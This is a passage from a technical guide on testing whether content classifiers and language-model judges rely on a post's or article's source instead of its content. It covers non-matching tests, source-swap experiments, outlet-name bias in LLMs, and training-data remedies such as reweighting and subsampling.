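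To find a lower bound, the researchers trained another classifier with a random sample of undisclosed posts as its negative examples. This labelled many hidden advertisements as organic, which made the classifier less likely to flag similar posts. It still estimated that 81.7% of sponsored posts were undisclosed. This is only a lower bound if disclosed advertisements sound at least as commercial as hidden ones, which is plausible but unproven. The exact percentage is uncertain, but only a large error would bring it below half. Several earlier studies had used this kind of negative sample for their main results, treating every undisclosed post as organic.

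It may seem that the correction formula could replace the reviewers in a non-matching test. It can't if the classifier relies on the source, because the false positive rate then differs between sources. In the worked example, the classifier flags 60% of the videos from flagged channels and catches 90% of violations. Using the 5.9% false positive rate from other channels, the formula gives

(0.60 − 0.059) / (0.90 − 0.059) ≈ 0.64

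This would mean that 64% of the videos from flagged channels were violating, when the true figure is 15%. The formula gives the right answer only with the 54.7% rate from the flagged channels themselves, which the developer can't know until someone has reviewed a sample.

### Separating who wrote a text from whether it is true

Some of the clearest experiments with non-matching items use machine-written news, because researchers can have a machine write both true and false text. An early example is *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), where stylometry means the analysis of writing style. Detectors at the time were good at recognising machine-written text, and some researchers hoped this would help against fake news.

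Schuster and colleagues retrained a leading detector, Grover, for several tasks. When the task was to tell human articles from ones that a machine had extended, it was about 95% accurate, even if the machine had written only one sentence. They then kept the source the same and varied the truth by having Grover's text generator answer questions about CNN articles. People labelled the answers as true or false, and the detector had to tell them apart. Its accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. Some of that accuracy came from length, since false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%. In another task, the researchers reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing "not" and "no". With two changes per article, the detector got 53% right.

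The detector did poorly partly because the text contained too little evidence. One volunteer who did the CNN task with the same information reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, while another who could look things up reached 0.84. Current language models know far more than Grover did, and many can search the web, so these scores are weak evidence of how they would perform. But the experiment shows why a high score at identifying the source isn't evidence that a detector can judge truth.

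Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, came closer to a full non-matching test. They trained detectors on celebrity news that included both true and false human-written articles but only false machine-written ones. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles and tested the detectors on the paraphrases. The table shows how often one detector, RoBERTa-Large, labelled each type of article fake.

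| | True articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19.1% | 78.0% |
| Written by a machine | 75.8% | 99.9% |

If machine authorship is treated as the flagged source, the source gap is 56.7 points. The detector called true machine-written articles fake almost as often as it called false human-written articles fake. It also missed 22% of the false human-written articles and almost none of the false machine-written ones, so both error rates differed by source. Results varied among the other nine detectors, but even the best passed only 58% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, while all ten passed at least 80% of the true human-written articles.

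The two sets of true articles match unusually closely because each paraphrase tells the same story as its original. ChatGPT may have introduced some errors, though Su and colleagues filtered the paraphrases by hand. When they added paraphrased true articles to the training data, the share of these articles that RoBERTa-Large labeled as true rose from 24.2% to 90.7%, which suggests that the original training set caused most of the problem.

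*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) trained detectors on various mixtures of true and false articles written by people and machines. Even detectors trained only on human-written articles generally caught more of the machine-written false articles than of the human-written ones. Machine-written fakes may therefore be easier to detect partly for reasons other than the training labels, such as a blander style that resembles some human fakes.

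*CrisisFake* (2026), a study of disaster messages on social media, gives a practical reason to separate detecting false messages from detecting machine-written ones. A person caught in a disaster may use a language model to translate a real call for help, and someone else may write a false rumour without one. An emergency service that ignored every message its detector attributed to a machine could miss the call for help and accept the rumour.

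### Recent models and online video

Recent language models sometimes judge equally true articles differently depending on genre. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested this with a design much like the one for the source gap. Four models each judged 1,421 true celebrity gossip articles and 379 true hard news articles from the same collection as real or fake, using only the text. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the gossip and 7.4% of the hard news fake, a gap of 10.1 points (95% interval 6.8 to 13.4). For GPT-5.2 the gap was 8.8 points (20.9% against 12.1%). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called articles in either group fake and showed no meaningful gap.

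Genre and source are different, but a gossip site publishes mostly gossip, so a bias against the genre would affect the site in much the same way. Small gaps also need careful interpretation, because a model that never called anything fake would have no gap. A non-matching test should therefore always report how many false items the model catches. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught only 51.3% of the fake entertainment articles, despite its false alarms.

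The results were also surprisingly noisy. When Lai retested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 gossip articles it had wrongly called fake, using the same prompt and the setting meant to minimise randomness, it changed its answer on 94. Anyone testing a language model should run each item several times and average the results.

Few tests of this kind have been published for video platforms. Jo and Wojcieszak's dataset includes who uploaded each video and whether reviewers found it harmful, but their study doesn't report how often a classifier flags harmless videos from each channel. A developer could start with this dataset or the one by Liaw and colleagues, but both consist largely of videos from suspect channels or searches, so the matched harmless videos would have to come from elsewhere. Until then, estimates of the source gap on video platforms will rest mostly on analogies with text.

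### The objection that these are harder cases

A large source gap doesn't prove that the classifier recognises the source, because harmless videos from flagged channels may be harder to judge. For example, a channel that often promotes fake cures may post a harmless video about herbal tea that uses much of the same vocabulary. A classifier that looked only at content could have more trouble with this video than with a herbal tea video from a cookery channel.

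Matching on topic and format reduces this problem, but the videos may still differ in how close they come to breaking the rules. In the worked example, suppose that 85 of the 170 harmless videos from flagged channels are borderline and that the classifier flags all 85. It would then have flagged only 8 of the other 85, or 9.4%, which is close to the 5.9% in other channels. Borderline videos could therefore explain almost the whole gap, but only if they made up half of the harmless videos from flagged channels and the classifier got every one wrong.

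Reviewers can check this by rating how close each video comes to a violation, still without seeing the source. The developer then compares only the videos that every reviewer rated clearly harmless. If the classifier flags half of a channel's music videos and holiday greetings in this group, the difficulty of the videos doesn't convincingly explain the errors.

The errors on violating videos provide a second check. If videos from flagged channels were just harder to judge, we would expect both more false alarms and more misses on them. A source shortcut raises the scores of all videos from flagged channels, so it causes more false alarms but fewer misses. The worked example fits the second pattern, because the classifier catches 90% of violations in flagged channels and 45% in trusted ones. This is not conclusive either, since flagged channels may break the rules more blatantly.

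Lai tried to rule out writing style as a source of difficulty by having a model rewrite 50 true gossip articles to read like hard news. The share that GPT-5.2 called fake rose from 22% to 32%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's share stayed at 10%. Lai concludes that style alone doesn't explain the gap. The results fit this conclusion, but the sample is small. After the rewriting, GPT-5.2 corrected two false alarms and made seven new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected three and made three new ones, which could happen just because its answers are inconsistent.

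The models' explanations give the objection some support. In 29 of 85 false alarms that Lai examined, the main reason given was that nobody could verify claims about a person's private life, which is a real difficulty for a model that sees only the text. In another 21, the main reason was that entertainment journalism is untrustworthy as a genre, which looks more like a shortcut. Six showed both patterns, and the rest were unclear. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

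A creator with 93 wrongly flagged videos is harmed equally whether the classifier made errors because the content was difficult or because it relied on the channel's identity. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the content is difficult, the classifier needs more training examples near the borderline, or more of its decisions need human review. A source shortcut would remain even if the classifier became much better at judging content.

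## Changing the source cue while keeping the content fixed

Comparing harmless videos from flagged channels with similar videos from other channels always leaves some doubt, because any two videos differ in more than their source. The source-swap test can remove most of that doubt. The developer takes one video, changes only what identifies its channel, and runs the classifier again. If the classifier's answer changes, the difficulty of the content can't be the reason. Developers also use probes and attribution, which are often easier to run but prove less.

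### What each tool can show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal representation, the list of numbers that the model computes from an item before it gives an answer. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains the probe to predict each item's source from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the source, but the model's answer may not depend on that information. Suppose the last layer computes its score as w · h, where h is the representation and w is a list of weights, and a source cue shifts h in the direction u. The score then changes in proportion to w · u. If that product is zero, the cue has no effect on the answer, even though a probe can identify the source perfectly.

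Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Many use the gradient, which measures how the classifier's score responds to a very small change in that part. These methods can point researchers to a logo or a sentence that nobody had thought to check. But the response to a very small change may differ from the effect of removing the logo, and different methods can disagree about the same prediction.

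A source-swap test measures how a classifier's predictions change when the source cue changes and the content stays the same. If f is the classifier, c the content and s the source cue, the test compares f(s, c) with f(s′, c), where s′ is a different source cue. The flip rate is the share of items whose predicted label changes. Only this test shows directly that the classifier uses a cue, but it covers only the cues that the developer tries. For example, a classifier's predictions may stay the same when a channel's logo is swapped but change when the presenter's voice is.

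### Cues in news articles

In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) used all three tools on classifiers that label news articles left, center or right. They took 27,327 articles from the dataset of Baly and colleagues and treated each article's label as a rating of its outlet, since the two nearly always match.

To find the cues, they trained a separate model to identify each article's outlet, which it did with 84% accuracy. They then used attribution to find the sentence in each article that most helped the model identify the outlet. They deleted that sentence and repeated the process until the model gave the outlet a probability below 10%. Grouping similar sentences produced an average of 17.6 groups per outlet.

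Some cues were whole sentences, such as newsletter notices in the *New York Times* and Politico. Others were templates, such as NPR's "Update at" followed by a time. The rest were habits within sentences. Fox News often used double dashes, NPR capitalised words such as "On" and "To", and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Times* wrote "Mr."

For the probe, Chun and colleagues trained six classifiers on political leaning, froze them, and replaced the last layer with a new one that predicted the outlet. Its predictions were right for 54% to 78% of articles, depending on the model. They take this to imply that the classifiers use the outlet to predict leaning, but a probe can't establish that. Some of the accuracy may come from the leaning itself, since knowing that an article is right-leaning rules out most outlets. BERT and RoBERTa, which had the highest accuracy, may also have represented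 the outlet's style before they were trained on political leaning. Probing them before that training would have shown how much it added, but the main text reports no such comparison.

The insertion experiment is stronger evidence. Chun and colleagues collected cue sentences from nine outlets, three for each leaning. They added each sentence to the start of 500 test articles and left the rest of the text unchanged. On average, this changed the predicted leaning of 62% of articles for BERT, 57% for RoBERTa, and 53% for a model that combined RoBERTa with a graph network. The averages for the other three models were between 29% and 44%.

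These averages cover only the most effective cues. Chun and colleagues kept the top 50% of the whole sentences and templates and the top 5% of the sentences that contained a habit, which leaves about 210 of the 1,934 sentences they tried. BERT's average flip rate was 49% for the whole sentences and templates they kept and 75% for the habit sentences. If the discarded sentences had no effect, the averages over every sentence would be 25% and 4%, so the true averages must lie between these figures and the published ones. The experiment shows that one sentence can often change the answer, but it doesn't measure how often a typical cue would.

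The main text also reports no neutral control, such as an equally long sentence that no outlet is known for. Any new opening might change some close decisions, particularly for BERT, which reads only the beginning of a long article. The differences between outlets suggest that this effect isn't the whole explanation. Whole sentences and templates from Politico flipped 72% of BERT's predictions, compared with 18% for those from The Hill. Chun and colleagues suggest that frequency explains the difference, since one of the Politico cues appears in about 250 articles and one from The Hill in about 50.

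Sentences that show an outlet's stylistic habit are harder to interpret. A real Fox News sentence with a double dash may also contain political content, so some of its effect could be legitimate. A newsletter notice is a cleaner test because it has no bearing on an article's politics. Chun and colleagues also built a model designed to ignore such cues, and its flip rates were much lower.

### Finding out whether the picture or the text decided

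Many classifiers receive images and text together, so a source cue may be in either. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, propose a way to combine attribution with a swap. Their method searches for realistic edits to the image and the text that change the classifier's answer. It then scores four combinations: both originals, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edits. If v is the log-odds of the classifier's original answer, log(p/(1 − p)), the contributions are

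image = v(image) − v(neither)

text = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

where the brackets say which inputs are original. Suppose v is 4 with both originals, 3 with only the original image, −1.5 with only the original text and −2 with neither. The image then contributes 5, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0.5, so the image accounts for about 83% of the total.

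Hasić and colleagues tested this on a shortcut they had planted. They trained a classifier to label 2,182 radiology studies, each an image with a written report, as normal or abnormal. In 6% of the studies, a hospital marker reading "RVS" on the image indicated "abnormal". When the marker contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed it 97% of the time. The text received 71.7% of the attribution in studies without the marker, but the image received 77.7% in studies with it. In the example they show, removing the marker changed the answer from "abnormal" to "normal", while editing only the text did not.

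The method flags a prediction for review if its contributions look unusual next to those of a reference group. At one threshold it flagged every study with the marker and none without it, though the test used at most ten of each. The method suits rare shortcuts, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss common ones. For example, if a channel's logo appears in a large share of the training videos, relying on the logo is normal for the classifier and may not look unusual in the comparison. Each item takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method is more practical for an audit than for screening every upload.

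They tested older attribution methods on two classifiers, one trained on a task solvable only from the text and the other on a task solvable only from the image. Multiplying each input by its gradient identified the text as the more important input for only 12% of items in the text task. Another method, MM-SHAP, identified the correct input for 97% of items in the text task but only 28% in the image task. A developer should therefore try an attribution method on a model with a known shortcut before trusting it on one whose shortcuts are unknown.

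### What research on fake voices adds

Voice anti-spoofing systems try to tell a real person's speech from speech that a machine has produced or altered. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) points out that a speech generator often has a characteristic voice, which a detector may learn instead of more general signs of synthesis. This is much like recognising a channel by its presenter.

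Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) studied shortcuts by adding artificial cues to one class of recordings but not the other in both the training and test data. A detector that relies on the cue can look nearly perfect if the cue appears in the same class in both sets, but do worse than chance if the cue moves to the other class in the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, January 2026) develops this approach and also applies it to speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. Both studies use regression to estimate how a cue affects the classifier's scores, because it can change the scores considerably without changing the error rate.

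Classifiers don't always learn a planted cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested sound classifiers with and without a background sound that had accompanied the target sound in training. The classifiers had learned the shortcut for four of the five sound pairs, but not for the dog and clock pair.

A swap also has to leave the real evidence intact. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) make this a condition of their test in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. Filtering out a band of frequencies may remove a cue, but it may also remove traces of synthesis, so a drop in performance is ambiguous. They consider changes to silence less ambiguous. In the benchmark they used, real and fake recordings differed in how much silence surrounded the speech, so the researchers added four seconds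 of silence or noise at the start or end.

The edits greatly increased the detection cost, a weighted measure of errors. Editing only the fake recordings raised one detector's cost to between 45 and 67 times its original level. These ratios are so large partly because the original cost was just 0.004. One of the edits raised that detector's cost to about 0.26, and raised another's only 2.4-fold, from 0.109 to about the same level. Reports of swap tests should give the levels before and after as well as the ratio.

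The edit may not be as clean as Rubio and colleagues suggest. Their detectors work on about four seconds of audio, so if they keep the beginning of a recording, four seconds of silence at the start would push out nearly all the speech, and any detector would fail. Padding at the end avoids this problem, and since all four versions of the edit raised the cost at least 45-fold, the main conclusion probably holds. A similar mistake is easy to make with video, for example by adding a long channel introduction when the classifier samples only the first minute.

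### Language models may know the source already

The classifiers discussed so far learned about sources mainly from labelled training data. A general-purpose language model used as a judge may have learned an outlet's reputation without any labelled data. Checks of the training labels can't reveal this reliance, but the developer can easily test for it by changing the outlet's name in the prompt.

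Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models (GPT-4.1 and recent versions of Qwen, Mistral, Phi, Llama and Gemma) to label articles left, center or right. Each model labeled 4,500 articles without an outlet name and then with each of nine names, such as The Guardian, BBC News and Fox News. Park and Kim repeated the test on the 1,273 hand-labeled articles from the hyperpartisan news competition. In both sets, all six models tended to shift their labels toward the named outlet's political reputation.

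Invented names also shifted the models' answers. On a scale where left is −1, center is 0 and right is 1, right-sounding names built from parts of real ones, such as "BreitWire", moved the average answer by 0.12 to 0.45 in the five models with published figures. Entirely made-up names such as "Patriot's Chronicle" moved it by 0.20 to 0.36 in four of those models and barely changed it in Phi-4. A model's answer can therefore depend on what a name suggests even if the source has no record, so an invented name is not automatically a neutral control.

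Park and Kim also measured gradients on 450 articles for two of the models. The words in the outlet's name had about three times the average gradient of the words in the article. This fits the swap results, though by itself it doesn't show which way the answer moved.

They summarise the effect in a score that combines how far the answers move (AS) with how often they move in the direction of the outlet's reputation (AC):

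SIPS = √((AS² + AC²)/2)

On the 4,500 articles, the six models scored between 0.39 and 0.53. The scale is misleading because a model that ignores every name scores 0.24, not zero. Such a model has an AC of 1/3 because AC counts an unchanged prediction as correct when the outlet is centrist.

The combined score can also fall when a remedy has mostly failed. Park and Kim used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the score fell, which lowered it for Qwen from 0.53 to 0.28. AS fell only from 0.439 to 0.385, so Qwen's answers still moved nearly as far, although Park and Kim conclude that it had become insensitive to outlet names. AC fell to 0.088, well below the 1/3 of a model that never changes its answer, so on at least 74% of articles, at least one of the three centrist names must have changed the answer. The new prompt mainly stopped the shifts from following the outlets' reputations.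 It worked better for some other models, including GPT-4.1, whose AS fell from 0.266 to 0.094.

#### Choosing which outlet to cite

*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models choose sources when answering questions. For each of 1,340 questions, a model received two articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and had to cite one. The researchers measured the difference between the number of left and right citations as a percentage of all citations. They then removed the outlets' names or swapped them between the two articles.

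The last two columns of the table separate the effects of text and name, assuming the two effects add. The result with real names is then text + name, and the result with swapped names is text − name, so half their sum is the effect of the text and half their difference is the effect of the name.

| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names | Effect of text | Effect of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
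| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The name mattered more than the text for four of the five models, but not for GPT-4o, which still cited the left-leaning outlet's article more often after the swap. Dai and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that swapping almost fully reverses the preference. The "text" column may also partly reflect the source, since an article without its outlet's name still has the outlet's style. The overall preferences are modest. A score of 9.2 means GPT-4o cited the left-leaning outlet about 55% of the time.

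Telling the models to avoid bias increased their preference for left-leaning outlets in nearly every case. This and the Qwen result are good reasons to rerun the swap after changing a prompt instead of assuming the instruction worked.

Dai and colleagues also asked the models to identify an article's political leaning. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time when given only the text and 99.8% when given only the outlet's name. This comparison favours the name, because the correct answers were ratings of the outlets. It shows that the models can reproduce those ratings, but not that they judge articles poorly.

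#### Attributing a statement to a person

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which made 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the other nine attributed the statement to one of the four models, an unspecified language model, "a person", or a person from France, China or the United States.

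When no author was given, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On the same political topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok, 2.6 for o3-mini, and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

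In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, an expectation that has no bearing on whether the statement is right. The effect depended on the topic. For statements about the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was 1.2 points higher with a Chinese author than with no author named.

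All the language models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. They may be smaller now, judging by Nahar and colleagues' results. But leaving the name out of the prompt hides the source less reliably than it did in 2025, because current models can sometimes recognise an author from unsigned text. The test is worth rerunning on any new model used as a judge.

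### A protocol for the source-swap test

The developer first chooses several cues for each source, such as the name, the logo, the introduction and a typical sign-off. Feature attribution can suggest others. If the developer wants to report only the strongest cues, they should choose them on one set of items and measure their effect on another. Otherwise the measured effect will be too high, because some cues will have ranked highest by chance.

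Each cue needs a neutral control of the same kind, length and position. For a channel's introduction, this might be a plain title card with unfamiliar music. The developer should edit and compress every version in the same way so that traces of the editing don't affect the comparison. Ideally, the developer should also remove the item's own cues before adding new ones, since a video with two channels' logos is unlike anything the classifier will process in use.

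Reviewers who don't know the purpose of the test then check whether the swap changed the correct label. This check matters most when a cue overlaps with the content. For example, a sign-off that offers a discount code may identify a channel, but it is also evidence that the video is an advertisement. The developer should drop any swap that changes the correct label.

Developers should swap cues in both directions, putting cues from flagged sources on harmless items and cues from trusted sources on violating ones. For example, a developer could take 400 harmless videos, 20 of which the classifier flags, and add one of three introductions to each.

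| Introduction added | Newly flagged | No longer flagged | Flip rate | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 4 | 4.0% | +0.1 |
| From a flagged channel | 72 | 2 | 18.5% | +1.4 |
| From a trusted channel | 6 | 11 | 4.3% | −0.5 |

The flagged channel's introduction raises the log-odds of a violation by 1.3 more than the neutral one does. That would raise a classifier's estimate of a 20% chance that a video violates the rules to about 48%.

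The trusted channel's introduction lowers the log-odds by 0.6 relative to the neutral introduction. Flip rates alone don't reveal this effect, because most harmless videos were already below the threshold and lowering their scores doesn't change the classifier's decision. But the same shift would lower a violating video's score from 60% to about 45%, and a classifier with a threshold of 50% would miss the violation.

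For a language model used as a judge, the developer can compare its judgments of the same text with no source name, a neutral description of the source, and several real names. A press release on Germani and Spitale's study, carried by the German science news service idw, similarly recommends asking the same question with and without the source. Here too, each version needs several runs. Park and Kim found that outlet names changed the emotional tone of news summaries, but they generated the summaries with some randomness and did not report a comparison between repeated runs with the same name, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

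If no swap has much effect but the classifier still flags far more harmless videos from flagged channels than clearly comparable videos from other channels, it may be responding to a cue that is harder to swap, such as the presenter's voice or editing style.

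## Changing the training data to weaken the link

If these tests show that a classifier relies on the source, the developer can change the training data so that the source predicts the label less well or is harder to recognise. The table groups the main options by what they change.

| What changes | Remedy | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Judge each item individually | Reviewers' time | Items have inherited their labels |
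| Choice of items | Collect both labels from each source | Searching for rare items | Many sources have only one label |
| Choice of items | Cap the items per source | Discarded data | A few sources supply much of a class |
| Choice of items | Add sources | Collection, often with poorer labels | The classifier will meet many new sources |
| Influence of items | Reweight or subsample | Less stable training, or less data | Most sources have some items of each label |
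| Content of items | Strip known cues | Very little | Nearly always, but not as the only remedy |
| Content of items | Rewrite in a neutral style | A model call per item, and some lost evidence | The wording itself is not evidence |

### Judging items individually

Correct labels come first because most of the other remedies depend on them. If every video inherits its channel's label, no video's label differs from its channel's, so there are no non-matching items to collect or give more weight.

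The study by Park and colleagues shows how much work it takes to label articles by hand. Three coders went through four rounds of practice and a reliability test on 110 articles. Two of them then split 1,000 articles between them and set aside nearly 30%, because 93 were unrelated to American politics, 104 were neutral and 97 were unverifiable. Even after training, the coders agreed less on credibility than on political leaning (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 versus 0.91).

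The classifier trained on these labels was 74.5% accurate, little better than always answering "true", which would be right 73.1% of the time because 516 of the 706 articles were true. (The paper gives this baseline as 58.9%, which doesn't fit its own counts.) The classifier got 81.5% right on liberal articles and 65.9% on conservative ones. Park and colleagues interpret this gap as political bias, but always answering "true" would give 80.3% and 64.0%, so most of the gap comes from the different shares of true articles in the two groups. The classifier seems to have learned little about truth, perhaps because it had only about 565 training articles and used features such as the number of question marks. Labeling articles individually can reveal that a model is weak at judging content, but doesn't by itself fix the weakness.

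Some researchers consider the extra work unnecessary. *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (2021) cites earlier studies in which models trained on website-level labels lost almost no accuracy when tested on article-level labels, because the two were strongly correlated. Such a correlation is plausible for political leaning, where Park and colleagues found 95% agreement, but not for credibility, where they found 51%.

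Baly and colleagues had a label for each article, but nearly all of these matched the outlet's. Adding their model's representation of an article to information about its outlet improved accuracy little or not at all, unless they had first trained the model to ignore the source. Accurate labels can't weaken a link that really exists in the items, so the developer also has to change which items are in the dataset.

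### Collecting both labels from each source

Harmless items from flagged sources are usually easy to find by random sampling, but violating items from trusted sources are much rarer. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, found that on average 36.7% of the items in 63 datasets were abusive, although the share on real platforms is probably below 1%. To limit the bias that targeted searches for abuse introduce, they recommend combining several sampling methods and drawing on varied users, times and platforms.

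They also suggest altering real items, sometimes just enough to change the correct label. For example, if a trusted outlet has no violating articles, a writer could insert a violation into one of its articles without changing the outlet's style. Such items may not closely resemble real violations, but they give the classifier some evidence that an article in the outlet's style can be harmful.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much mixing is needed in a mirror image of this problem. Their classifier had to recognise which of two English Bible translations a text came from, so style was the legitimate evidence and content was the shortcut. If the training data contain different passages from each translation, the classifier can learn which passages belong to which translation and ignore the style. The researchers controlled this with an overlap parameter:

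α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

C is the passage, S is the translation, and H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing the text. At α = 0 the translations share no passages, and at α = 1 they share all of them. The amount of training data stayed the same throughout.

| Overlap in training (α) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the same overlap | 94.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
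| Accuracy when all passages are shared | 55.3% | 65.4% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

With no overlap in training, the classifier did little better than guessing when the passage was no longer informative. An overlap of 0.4 recovered about 20 of the 31 points lost, and raising it beyond 0.8 brought no further gain. Partial mixing is therefore worthwhile. The ordinary test score fell as overlap increased, so a developer who chose a training set by that score would pick the one with no overlap, which performed worst when the passage was uninformative.

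The same measure applies to a source shortcut if C is the source and S is the label. In the 1,000-video example, knowing the channel removes 53% of the uncertainty about the label, so α is 0.47. The accuracies in the table won't apply here, because they come from one model and from passages that were either fully shared or not shared at all, whereas a video channel usually has some videos with each label, in unequal numbers.

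### Capping and adding sources

Capping the number of examples per source limits how much a classifier can gain by recognising one prolific source, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the link between that source and a label. Suppose a channel has 1,000 violating videos and no harmless ones. After a cap of 100, the channel still predicts "violating" perfectly. If the channel also had 100 harmless videos, a cap of 100 per label would leave equal numbers of each and remove the link.

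Arango and colleagues capped each user at 250 tweets per class, which cut their dataset from 14,949 tweets to 5,576. They then added hateful tweets from other people, bringing the total to 7,006. After these changes, F1 for hateful tweets on a separate dataset rose from 21% to 53% for one classifier and from 22% to 62% for the other.

Much of this gain came from flagging more tweets of every kind. The first classifier caught 64% of hateful tweets, up from 13%, but it also flagged 58% of harmless ones, up from 4%, so it was no better at telling them apart. The second classifier did get better at this. It caught 87% of hateful tweets, up from 13%, and flagged 68% of harmless ones, up from 7%, which widened the difference between the two rates from about 7 points to 20. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the cap, because the new users and a higher share of hateful tweets were introduced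 at the same time.

Adding sources works by making each source's cues rarer. A logo that appears in a fifth of the training videos affects what the classifier learns much more than one that appears in a five-hundredth. With more sources, the classifier is more likely to learn from evidence that recurs across many channels. This doesn't help with habits that flagged sources share, such as sensational headlines.

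Kishi and colleagues' results with NELA suggest that variety can partly make up for poor labels. Adding about 408,000 NELA articles with inherited labels to ISOT raised BERT's F1 from 0.35 to 0.70 on one other news dataset and from 0.22 to 0.59 on another. Training on NELA alone gave 0.67 and 0.60, so ISOT contributed almost nothing. Some of the gain may come from recognising outlets that appear in both NELA and the test data.

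Adding sources can also make the problem worse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that looks for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. If one hospital's notes were chosen because they are likely to mention drug abuse, the classifier may learn to associate that hospital's writing with drug abuse, and overestimate how often it is mentioned when the hospital later sends ordinary notes. If possible, a new source should supply examples of both labels, unlike the collection of hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues added.

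### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting keeps every item but changes how much each one counts in training. An item from source s with label y gets the weight

w(s, y) = P(s)P(y)/P(s, y)

where each P is a share of the training data. The numerator is the share that this combination would have if source and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has.

In the 1,000-video example, half the videos come from flagged channels and half are violating, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every group. Matching videos get a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56, and non-matching ones get 0.25/0.05 = 5. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 videos, and whether a channel is flagged no longer predicts the label.

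Reweighting fails if a source has only one label. P(s, y) then equals P(s), so every item from that source gets the weight P(y), and the source still predicts the label perfectly. For the missing label, the formula divides by zero, and there are no items to weight. Reweighting therefore can't help with ISOT or with inherited labels.

It is also unstable if a combination is rare. Take a channel with 500 violating videos and three harmless ones, in a dataset where half of all videos are violating. Each harmless video gets a weight of about 84 and each violating one about 0.5. If a reviewer has mislabelled one of the three, that mistake counts as much as 167 of the channel's violating videos. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted items would carry the same amount of information:

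effective number = (Σw)²/Σw²

It gives about 12 videos out of 503 for this channel, and 360 for the 1,000-video example. A developer can limit the problem by grouping similar channels or setting a maximum weight, but some of the link will remain.

Subsampling is a simpler alternative. As *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes it, the developer groups the items by label and attribute (here the source), then randomly removes items until every group is the size of the smallest. The 1,000-video example would shrink to 200, with 50 in each group.

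Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared reweighting and subsampling on four benchmarks with shortcuts such as the background of a bird photograph. Accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst averaged 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.4% with reweighting and 78.8% with subsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first because it is faster and stays stable during long training. In a small artificial example, reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right time. A flexible model can eventually memorise the few heavily weighted items, which then stop influencing training, and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

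Stopping training at the right time requires a validation set labeled with each item's group. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.2 points with reweighting and 10.4 with subsampling. A developer who can record the source of only some items should therefore start with the validation set.

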